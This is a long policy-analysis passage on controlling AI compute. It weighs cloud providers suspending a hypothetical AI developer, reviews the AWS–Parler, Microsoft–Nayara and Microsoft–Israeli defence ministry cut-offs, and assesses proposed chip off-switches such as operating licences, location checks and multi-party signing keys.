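
How much disruption is acceptable depends on what it would prevent. If criminals were using Larkfield's model to shut down intensive-care units and nobody could isolate their requests, losing the model for a few hours would be worth it for almost everyone. The same disruption would be hard to justify if Larkfield had only sent in a report two weeks late.

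### When the developer stops the misuse itself

Larkfield can act much more precisely than its cloud company. It knows which accounts sent which requests, so it can close the criminals' accounts within minutes and leave the other 99.9% of the traffic alone. The closure takes effect on every supplier's machines at once. Larkfield can also withdraw the model and return its users to an older version, without any of the difficulties the cloud company would face in doing so.

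AWS's terms already require a customer to suspend a user's access immediately if it learns that the user has violated the customer's obligations. AWS also treats anything a customer allows or helps its users to do as the customer's own act. If Larkfield knowingly leaves the criminals' accounts open, it breaks its contract, even if it never intended an attack.

After Larkfield closes the criminals' accounts, they can open new ones with stolen identities, and Larkfield may need several attempts to recognise them. Withdrawing the model would stop them more reliably, but it would cost Larkfield revenue and could embarrass it shortly before a share sale. A developer choosing between a quick ban and an expensive withdrawal will often persuade itself that the ban is enough.

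The cloud company's power to withdraw compute is therefore most useful for making Larkfield act. It could send Larkfield the evidence and demand that it close the accounts within six hours. In that time, the attackers in the earlier example would reach six more networks. If Larkfield complied, no innocent user would lose anything. If it refused, the cloud company could suspend the misused workload, and the rest of the account only if that failed. If Larkfield has lost control of its systems, the cloud company should go straight to suspension, because a demand would only waste time.

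## What do past cut-offs by cloud companies show?

Cloud companies have already suspended customers, and three of these cases have a fairly full public record. None of the three customers was an AI developer, but each went through an accusation, a sudden loss of service and a search for another supplier, which is much of what Larkfield would face.

In January 2021 AWS stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives, after supporters of President Trump attacked the US Capitol on January 6. AWS said Parler was failing to deal with posts that encouraged violence. In July 2025 Microsoft stopped serving Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft, days after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some services it sold to Israel's defence ministry, after The Guardian reported that the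 military intelligence agency Unit 8200 was using Microsoft's cloud, Azure, to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls.

| | AWS and Parler | Microsoft and Nayara | Microsoft and Israel's defence ministry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated ground | Posts encouraging violence, against AWS's acceptable-use policy | EU sanctions of July 18, 2025 | Microsoft's ban on mass surveillance of civilians |
| How the supplier learned of it | Reports about posts on the site | Published sanctions | Press reports, then its own business records |
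| Time to cut-off | Weeks after AWS first complained, by its account, and one to two days after final notice | About four days after the sanctions | Six to seven weeks after The Guardian's report |
| What it cut | All AWS services | Email, Teams messaging and access to stored data | Specified storage and AI subscriptions |
| What it left running | Nothing | Not disclosed | Cybersecurity work, desktop software and other services |
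| Where the customer went | A bare-bones site on a Russian-owned service, then a smaller American host | The Indian company Rediff, for email, until Microsoft restored service | Another cloud provider, reportedly AWS |
| Court or regulator | A federal judge refused to order AWS to restore service | A Delhi court closed the case without ruling for either side | Ireland's privacy regulator was assessing a complaint in December 2025 |

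### Who found the problem

As far as the record shows, none of these cases began with a supplier measuring what its customer's machines were doing. Parler's users posted in public, so anyone could report them. Nayara's case needed no investigation because a supplier can look up whether a company is sanctioned, much as it could look up whether a developer has a licence.

Microsoft had much more trouble establishing the facts. According to SecurityWeek, the Associated Press and The Guardian had reported on the Israeli military's use of Azure earlier in 2025. Microsoft (2025) announced in May that it had interviewed dozens of employees, hired an outside firm and found no evidence that the ministry had broken its terms. On August 6 The Guardian made a more specific accusation, about phone recordings and a particular unit. Microsoft then hired the law firm Covington & Burling, and the second review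 found evidence supporting parts of the story.

In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Smith (2025), told employees that the reviewers had worked from the company's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and had not opened the ministry's files. The company's records contained evidence about the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Smith thanked The Guardian because its sources had information that Microsoft could not get without breaking its privacy commitments to customers.

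A supplier's business records can therefore help to confirm a precise accusation, even if the supplier would never have found the problem from them alone. Similarly, the billing records of Larkfield's cloud company could support a former employee's story if it named the project and the dates of an unauthorised launch, but they would be nearly useless for checking a general complaint that Larkfield's model was harmful.

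The people who knew most about the customer's activities may have worked for the supplier. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) cites a report in the Israeli newspaper Globes that Microsoft investigated whether its Israeli subsidiary had been open enough with headquarters about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. The subsidiary's head left after that investigation. Local managers who depend on a large customer have a reason not to ask what it is doing, and so would staff selling chips to an AI developer.

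Microsoft's final account, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, lists changes that partly address this. The company is tightening its checks before it signs national-security contracts, and employees can now report suspected misuse anonymously. The Decoder objects that nobody examined the data, so the inquiry left open what the military had stored and how it had used it. Microsoft could reply that a cloud company would soon lose most of its customers if it read their files whenever a newspaper accused them. A contract could instead let an independent auditor examine the data, which would give some oversight without the company reading its customers' files itself.

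### From accusation to cut-off

AWS emailed Parler on January 9, 2021, to say that it would suspend all services at 11:59 p.m. the next day. The companies disagreed about what had led to this, according to the US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021). AWS said it had complained repeatedly over several weeks without getting an adequate response, while Parler said AWS had seemed willing to cooperate and wanted to expand their business together. Parler admitted to a backlog of about 26,000 posts that might have encouraged violence, and blamed the backlog on a rush of new users after Twitter and Facebook banned Trump.

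Whichever account is right, AWS knew about violent posts on Parler for some time and cut it off only after a deadly riot, though the same contract would have allowed it to act earlier. A supplier with a clear right to suspend a customer may still put off using it until a disaster makes further delay look worse.

Microsoft moved faster against Nayara. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff* cites Reuters' sources as saying that Microsoft cut off Nayara's services on a Tuesday, apparently July 22, four days after the sanctions. ThePrint says it happened on a Monday. In a statement quoted by S&P Global, Nayara complained that Microsoft was relying on its own "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions and that no American or Indian law required the cut-off.

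By July 30 Microsoft had restored the services, although the EU had not lifted the sanctions. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) quotes Microsoft as saying it was in talks with the EU "towards service continuity". EU officials may have reassured it, or it may have read the rules too strictly at first. Either way, a supplier that fears a penalty for serving a banned customer, and expects little trouble for cutting off a permitted one, will tend to cut off service before checking whether it has to. A law against supplying unlicensed AI developers would create the same incentive, so it should give suppliers a quick way to get an official answer and protect them if they keep serving a customer while they wait.

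The Israeli case took longest, partly because Microsoft had to find out what had happened. Microsoft also gave the ministry a chance to show that its use was within the rules, as a fair procedure would require. According to the Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a reprint of The Guardian's story, Microsoft told Israeli officials of its decision late in the week before announcing it on September 25. Seven weeks is a reasonable time for handling a disputed accusation, but the system had reportedly been storing calls since 2022, so the misuse had already gone on for about three years.

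A developer without a required licence would probably lose service within days, as Nayara did. The case of a developer that secretly skipped its safety tests would be more like the ministry's. The supplier might act within weeks of getting a good tip, but it might not get one for years.

### What stayed on, and where the customers went

AWS cut off all its services to Parler. It had little choice if it wanted the violent posts offline, because the problem was how Parler moderated the whole site.

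Microsoft could be more selective with the ministry because the ministry held separate subscriptions. Microsoft disabled specific storage and AI subscriptions and kept providing cybersecurity help. The Decoder reports that agreements for Office and Windows also continued. Larkfield's cloud company could do something similar if Larkfield kept each model in its own labelled project. Microsoft's action is also decent evidence that a supplier will act against a powerful customer. Lawfare remarks that private companies as well as governments may use "kill switches", in this case to limit a state's surveillance.

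Even a selective cut-off can have unplanned effects. The Yeshiva World's *Microsoft Cloud Restrictions Complicate U.S. Case Against October 7 Suspect* describes court filings from the American prosecution of Mahmoud al-Muhtadi, whom prosecutors accuse of taking part in the October 7 attacks on Israel. Israel's domestic security service had given the FBI six recordings of phone calls. It later said it had not been able to access the originals since September 2025, because Microsoft had blocked the cloud services that held them. Al-Muhtadi has asked the court to stop the authentication of the copies, and the site, a minor one, reported no ruling in October 2026. If the account is right, Microsoft's block made evidence unavailable to a court on another continent a year later. Microsoft may still have the files. The case is a good argument for letting investigators retrieve evidence from a suspended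 account under supervision.

Most of the surveillance data had apparently gone long before the block. The Guardian's sources said Unit 8200 had kept as much as 8,000 terabytes of recordings in the Netherlands and moved them out of the country in early August, within days of the first article. Moving that much in a week takes a connection of about 106 gigabits a second:

8,000 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits ÷ 604,800 seconds ≈ 1.06 × 10¹¹ bits a second

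A large model's weights are thousands of times smaller, so a developer that learned of an investigation from the newspapers could copy them elsewhere long before the investigators finished. A supplier that wants to prevent this has to restrict outgoing transfers as soon as it has a credible accusation, before it knows whether the accusation is true.

Intelligence sources told The Guardian that the unit planned to move the recordings to AWS. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper. Microsoft later confirmed that the customer had ended up storing its data with another, unnamed provider, according to RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against Microsoft over Israeli data*. The recordings therefore apparently remained in storage after Microsoft ended its own role.

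The ministry's technology units have also moved much of their wider cloud work to Amazon and Google, according to a Globes report relayed by The Decoder. Under a programme called Nimbus, both companies had agreed to build data centres in Israel that would keep government data beyond the reach of foreign regulators. An AI developer that feared a cut-off could look for similar protection, so a supplier with strict conditions might lose the customers it most wanted to influence.

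The other two customers had a harder time. *Parler loses early legal battle* (Rosenblatt, 2021) reported that ten days after the cut-off, Parler had only a bare-bones web presence on a Russian-owned service. It returned in mid-February, after about five weeks, with help from SkySilk, a small American hosting company. Nayara got working email from Rediff within days, but Rediff could not recover old messages or files from Microsoft's cloud.

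The outage's cost to Nayara is hard to estimate. The company cut production at its refinery, but Hydrocarbon Processing attributes this to a lack of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts after the sanctions. Nayara's lawyers told the court on July 28 that the company was "immensely prejudiced". After Microsoft restored the services, Nayara announced that there was "no disruption to business continuity". Neither statement is a good measure of the damage, because the first was meant to persuade a judge and the second to reassure customers.

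### What the courts did

Parler sued on January 11, hours after going offline, and asked for an order restoring service until a trial. Judge Barbara Rothstein refused ten days later, on January 21. That is fast for a court, but it would be a long time for an AI company to be unable to serve its paying customers.

Parler's main contractual argument was that AWS had to give it 30 days to fix a breach. Rothstein pointed to the next clause, which let AWS end the agreement immediately if it had the right to suspend service, and any breach by Parler gave AWS that right. Parler had not denied that some posts broke the rules. It said the cut-off threatened it with extinction, but conceded that money could make up for much of the harm, which weakened its case for an emergency order. Rothstein also held that forcing AWS to host violent posts would not serve the public interest. She didn't dismiss Parler's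 claims, and ruled only that AWS did not have to restore service while the case continued.

A developer on similar terms could expect a similar answer if its model was plainly helping criminals, but would have a better chance in court if the evidence was disputed. Anyone could read Parler's posts, whereas a judge might need weeks of expert evidence to decide whether a model was dangerous.

SpaceX's motives might also look worse than AWS's did. Parler alleged that AWS had acted to help Twitter, but it had no evidence that the two companies had agreed on anything, and AWS did not yet host Twitter's main service. SpaceX would be cutting off a direct competitor of its own Grok. But Parler's type of antitrust claim would be harder to bring, because it required an agreement between separate companies and SpaceX could act alone to protect Grok.

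Nayara went to the Delhi High Court under India's arbitration law, which lets a judge grant temporary relief to a party in a contract dispute (Thyagarajan, *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*). On July 28, the judge gave Microsoft two days to appear but did not order it to restore anything (*Nayara Energy Limited versus Microsoft Corporation (India) Pvt. Ltd*, 2025). Microsoft restored the services before the hearing. ThePrint reported that the court had disposed of the case in Nayara's favour, but the court left both sides' arguments open and allowed Nayara to file again. A week later, the court added that Nayara could send Microsoft its grievances and that Microsoft had to address them.

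The lawsuit may have made Microsoft act sooner, or the talks with the EU may have been enough on their own. The timing fits both explanations. If the lawsuit helped, it did so by bringing Microsoft before a judge within two days, without any ruling on who was right. Even a developer with a weak contract might therefore benefit if a court can make the provider explain itself that quickly.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, complained to Ireland's Data Protection Commission that Microsoft had unlawfully processed the Israeli data in the first place. Some of its evidence came from whistleblowers inside Microsoft. On December 4, 2025, the commission said the complaint was "currently under assessment", according to Al-Monitor's *Microsoft faces complaint in EU over Israeli surveillance data* (2025). A supplier can therefore face legal action for continuing to serve a customer,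 as well as for cutting one off too soon. The first risk is smaller for compute suppliers, because few laws yet make them responsible for what a customer's model does.

### How far this applies to AI developers

These customers needed much more ordinary services than a leading AI developer does. Parler wanted web hosting, Nayara wanted email and office software, and Unit 8200 mainly wanted storage, along with some AI services. Many companies sell these services. A developer that lost 300,000 connected AI chips during a shortage could not replace them in the five weeks that Parler took. The three cases show fairly well how easily a developer could move its files, but they greatly understate how hard it would be to resume a large service.

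These cut-offs are also weak evidence of whether a supplier would give up a lot of revenue. Anthropic apparently provides about a third of SpaceX's revenue, and none of the customers that were cut off provided close to that share of their supplier's. AWS and Microsoft could act on principle, or to protect their reputations, without losing much revenue. Microsoft was also under pressure from employees and investors, and protesters had gathered at its headquarters.

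AWS and Microsoft also did not have to decide whether an AI system was safe. AWS judged posts that people could read, and Microsoft applied a sanctions list in one case and a rule about surveillance in the other. The Pentagon's order against Anthropic is not a useful precedent either, because it followed Anthropic's refusal to drop safety restrictions, not a broken safety promise.

The public record is also a biased sample. These cut-offs became public because a customer sued or journalists had sources. Suppose a cloud company warns 100 customers about misuse. Ninety fix the problem, eight leave quietly, and two lose their service and go to court. Outsiders see only two cases where the warning failed, even though nine out of ten warnings worked. Most real disputes could easily end out of public view too. AWS's earlier complaints to Parler might have stayed private if Parler had responded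 as AWS wanted.

The bias can also make suppliers look better than they are. If the same company ignored another 300 credible complaints because the customers were valuable, outsiders probably wouldn't hear about those either. So the three cases can't show how often a threat changes a customer's behaviour, or how often a supplier ignores a credible complaint. Cloud companies could publish yearly counts of complaints, warnings, repairs and suspensions without naming any customer. With such figures for AI developers, a regulator could at least tell whether suppliers were enforcing their own terms.

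## Could chips be made to stop when permission lapses?

AWS and Microsoft could cut customers off because the machines stood in their buildings. If Larkfield buys its 20,000 chips and installs them in its own data centre, the seller can't turn them off. A regulator could fine Larkfield or get a court order, which would often be enough in a country with effective courts. But the regulator would have much less influence over chips abroad, and none over chips it couldn't find. If conditions stayed with a chip after its sale, buying chips would also be a less attractive way to escape the conditions on rented machines.

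A remote command to stop is unreliable because the owner controls the building and the network, and can block it. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, points out that nobody can dependably send an "off" signal to hidden chips with no internet connection. In Petrie's design, the chip stops by itself unless it regularly receives fresh permission, called an operating licence. An owner who blocks incoming messages also blocks the next licence. The owner can't forge a licence, because that takes a secret key that only the licensing authority holds.

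### From request to expiry

To request a licence, the chip generates a long random number and sends it to the authority, probably through the owner. If the authority approves, it signs a licence for that number with its secret key. The chip checks the signature with a matching public key, which the manufacturer has built into the circuit. The public key can confirm a signature but can't produce one, so the chip contains no secret that would let its owner write licences. The owner can't reuse an old licence either, because every request contains a new number. Petrie puts the chance of a repeated number at about one in 10²⁵, even after 36 trillion licences.

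A valid licence adds to the chip's usage allowance. Each operation subtracts from it, and the chip stops when the allowance reaches zero. The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on.

Suppose a licence adds 1,000 units, a chip at full speed uses 40 units an hour, and Larkfield requests a licence once a day.

| Hour | Event | Allowance afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Larkfield switches the chip on and the first licence arrives | 1,000 |
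| 24 | The chip has 40 units left and gets a second licence | 1,040 |
| 48 | The chip has 80 units left and the authority refuses a third licence | 80 |
| 50 | The chip uses its last unit and stops | 0 |

The refusal stopped the chip within two hours here because the allowance had almost run out. If the authority had decided to stop Larkfield just after the renewal at hour 24, the chip could have worked for another 26 hours. Criminals breaking into one hospital network an hour would have reached 26 more networks in that time. A daily licence is therefore better at preventing weeks of further misuse than at stopping an attack in progress. A cloud company can switch off its own machines much faster.

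Shorter licences would reduce the delay, but a brief network failure could then stop every chip in a data centre. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, which would leave time to restore communication by satellite or deliver licences on a storage device. The reset to zero also means that, after a power cut, a hospital with its own chips would have to reach the authority before its AI systems could restart.

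### Thousands of locks on one chip

Petrie would put the lock in thousands of places on each chip. Each "security block" is a small circuit that checks its own licences and controls a simple but essential operation, such as adding numbers or routing data. Without permission, the block disables that operation and the chip no longer computes correctly. Someone trying to unlock the chip would have to get past most of the blocks without damaging the chip. The main aim is to stop a well-funded private group from secretly using 10,000 or more chips without permission.

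The blocks would take up little space. Each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks need at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100. Issuing the licences also looks manageable. With one licence per block per day, Larkfield's 20,000 chips would need 200 million licences a day, or about 2,300 a second, which a modest group of servers could produce.

These figures make it plausible that the locks would fit. But Petrie's paper presents a design, with circuit sizes taken from earlier work, and reports no tests on a finished chip. So it can't show how much the locks would slow a real chip, or how well they would resist skilled attackers with the chip in a laboratory.

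Reliability is uncertain too. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of breaking in a year, about 1% of chips with 10,000 blocks would develop a fault that year, or about 200 of Larkfield's 20,000. Designers might be able to add spare circuits, but they would have to avoid weakening the lock.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different design, in which a sealed case would hold the AI chip and a second chip, the guarantee processor, which could inspect everything going in and out. The guarantee processor might have to install an update about every three months, and would block the AI chip if it didn't. As with Petrie's licences, the AI chip would stop by default, so the owner would gain nothing by keeping the update out.

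A guarantee processor could also enforce more selective rules, such as requiring a licence only for jobs above a certain amount of compute. Larkfield could then lose permission to train a large model while hospitals kept using its small ones.

Petrie and Aarne's group are confident that some version of this is technically feasible, but expect early versions to be less secure and to support only simpler rules. Ansari notes that one processor in a sealed case is easier to protect physically than thousands of exposed blocks, but is a single point of failure. Nobody has yet published an estimate of how much this design would slow the AI chip.

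### Years from design to use

Ansari's April 2026 survey rates 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Cloud companies' control over customers' access is on the top step because they already use it widely. Hardware off-switches are two steps lower, among ideas that are technically plausible but have no working prototype.

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop this kind of on-chip control, and that it would take another four years to come into wide enough use. If the companies started in January 2027, the control would reach that point between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Ansari warns that by then chip manufacturing may be too spread out for governments to insist on locks.

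Chips sold before then would have no locks. This would matter more for small projects than for large ones. If the world's AI compute doubled every year and every new chip had a lock, the old chips would supply only a sixteenth of the total after four years. A developer that wanted to compete with the leaders would need new chips. But the 15 million H100 equivalents that existed in January 2026 are 750 times as many as Larkfield has. Thousands of smaller projects could run on old chips for as long as the hardware lasted, and those chips would probably become more valuable because they had no locks.

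Petrie had earlier proposed an off-switch in a chip's firmware (its built-in software), using security hardware that chips already contain. This would be the quickest version and might cover some existing chips, but it would be weaker against an owner with physical access.

Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, have described a similar scheme called offline licensing, in which a chip would fall to 1% of its normal performance once its licence expired. Ansari reports that they noted its similarity to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that activates features on processors customers have already bought. Intel's product is decent evidence that a licence can control part of a chip and that some customers will accept this. But losing an optional feature is much less serious than losing the use of the whole machine, so the product is weak evidence that customers would accept a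 licence covering all of it.

### What Congress and Nvidia have accepted

American legislation on chip security mostly concerns where chips are and who may buy them. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require the Commerce Department to set rules for tracking advanced AI chips after export, by monitoring either their location or inventories. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that on December 3 Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach the Act and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act is likely to become law, though it had not by December 4.

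The requirements Faisal describes are meant to catch smugglers. They don't include a way to stop a chip, and they would apply regardless of a developer's safety record. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged the smuggling problem to senators on December 3: "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

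In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment. As drafted, the act would also accept facility inspections or company statements instead of signals from the chips, so it doesn't depend entirely on new technology.

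Nvidia's later conduct gives Foster's account some support. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia said on November 30 it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI) based outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) adds that Nvidia gave no start date. It also cites an estimate from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, that such location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not always from Singapore.

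Ansari says one way to check a chip's location is to measure how long it takes to answer a coded message from a server at a known place. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide system of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years, a tiny fraction of the price of the chips.

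Nvidia accepts location checks but rejects remote control of its chips. "NVIDIA GPUs do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors," it wrote in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* in August 2025. It compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake after selling the car. Nvidia has a commercial reason to object, because foreign customers might buy fewer chips if the US government could turn them off.

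It also cited the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption chip that gave the government a way to read private messages. Researchers found serious flaws in it. The comparison is only partly fair, because an operating licence needn't let anyone read a user's data, and buyers could know about it in advance. But the Clipper Chip shows that an officially backed security design can contain serious mistakes, which would be much harder to correct in millions of finished chips than in software.

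A government could also turn a location check into an off-switch. Under "region locking", another proposal in Ansari's survey, a chip would stop working when it couldn't prove where it was. Companies that accept tracking today have some reason to worry that a later law might add a shutdown requirement.

### A single point of control

Nvidia's best argument is that a central control over many chips would be a target for attackers. Its GPUs are in hospital scanners, air-traffic radar and traffic-management systems as well as AI data centres. A government could reduce this danger by requiring locks only on chips made for large data centres, but many hospitals would still rely on models that run in those data centres.

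A thief who copied the licensing key could issue false licences, and chips that ought to stop would keep running. The theft wouldn't shut down anyone's chips as long as the real authority kept issuing licences. A mass shutdown would follow if someone destroyed every copy of the key, or if the authority refused to renew licences. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places, using separate keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several parties to sign each licence.

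The number of signatures involves a compromise. If *n* parties hold one key each and a licence needs *k* signatures, a thief needs *k* keys to forge a licence. The chips stop if *n* − *k* + 1 parties refuse to sign or lose their keys. With five parties:

| Signatures needed | Keys a thief needs | Refusals or lost keys that stop the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

Requiring all five signatures would let any one party shut everything down, so requiring three is more sensible. If each party had a 1% chance of losing its key in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least three would lose theirs is about one in 100,000. The real risk would be higher, because parties that use the same equipment or answer to the same government could fail together.

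A closely related idea is to require several parties to jointly approve a large training run. Nobody has built a prototype, and Ansari rates the idea as speculative. One open question is what should happen when a party doesn't reply. If silence counts as refusal, a broken connection in one office could shut down a hospital's AI systems. If it counts as consent, the authority could no longer stop a chip just by withholding a reply.

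A lawful authority could also abuse its power. Defense Secretary Hegseth's order against Anthropic stood for 27 days before a judge blocked it. If Hegseth had controlled daily licences for the chips Anthropic uses, the chips could have stopped within about a day, almost four weeks before the ruling. The judge would then have had to order the government to issue new licences, because suspending its refusal to renew them would have left the chips without permission.

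A law could require the authority to keep renewing licences until a court approved a refusal, with a short exception for emergencies. Splitting the keys among government agencies would help much less if the same president could give orders to all of them.

### Why other countries might refuse

States have objected to even a suspected foreign off-switch. After the United States lifted its restrictions on Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain whether the chip had a backdoor, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor says Nvidia*. Nvidia said the chip had none. China would be unlikely to welcome a switch that the American government openly controlled. Ansari expects many states to find such a concentration of power unacceptable, and considers this a bigger obstacle to disabling chips remotely than the engineering.

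Under the proposal by Petrie and colleagues, the design would be open source so that every country could inspect it, and a group of states could set the rules together. Inspection would help ease fears of secret functions, but it wouldn't satisfy a government that objects to the chip's known function.

Even if control were shared, so that a licence needed three signatures out of five, three allied governments could stop the other two countries' chips by refusing to sign. A country might still accept the locks if the arrangement gave it chips it couldn't otherwise import, as in the international supply bargains, or if its rivals' chips had the same locks. Otherwise it could buy from a manufacturer that didn't include them, and the extra sales would probably help that manufacturer improve its chips faster.

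### What a stopped chip could still do

Petrie's security blocks would stop all of a chip's work, which would affect innocent users much as closing a cloud account would. Offline licensing is milder, though perhaps not by much. At 1% of normal speed, an answer that usually takes ten seconds would take about 17 minutes. Larkfield could save its files and its customers could retrieve their records, but a nurse could not use the model during a shift.

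A guarantee processor might instead allow some work permanently. Petrie and Aarne's group include "irrevocably allowed workloads" among the possible baseline rules, along with a limit on how many chips may work together. If chips without a licence could still work in groups of up to eight, Larkfield's 20,000 could keep working as 2,500 separate groups. Small models that handled hospital paperwork would keep running, but a large training run would stop, as would any model that needed a few dozen chips.

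This guarantee would also make the system easier for other countries to accept, because a foreign government could restrict their largest projects but could not take away basic services. But someone has to choose the limit years in advance. Models become more efficient, so one that needs 40 chips today may need only eight in a few years. If that model turned out to be dangerous, the guarantee would still protect it, and lowering the limit would break the promise that had persuaded those countries to accept the locks.
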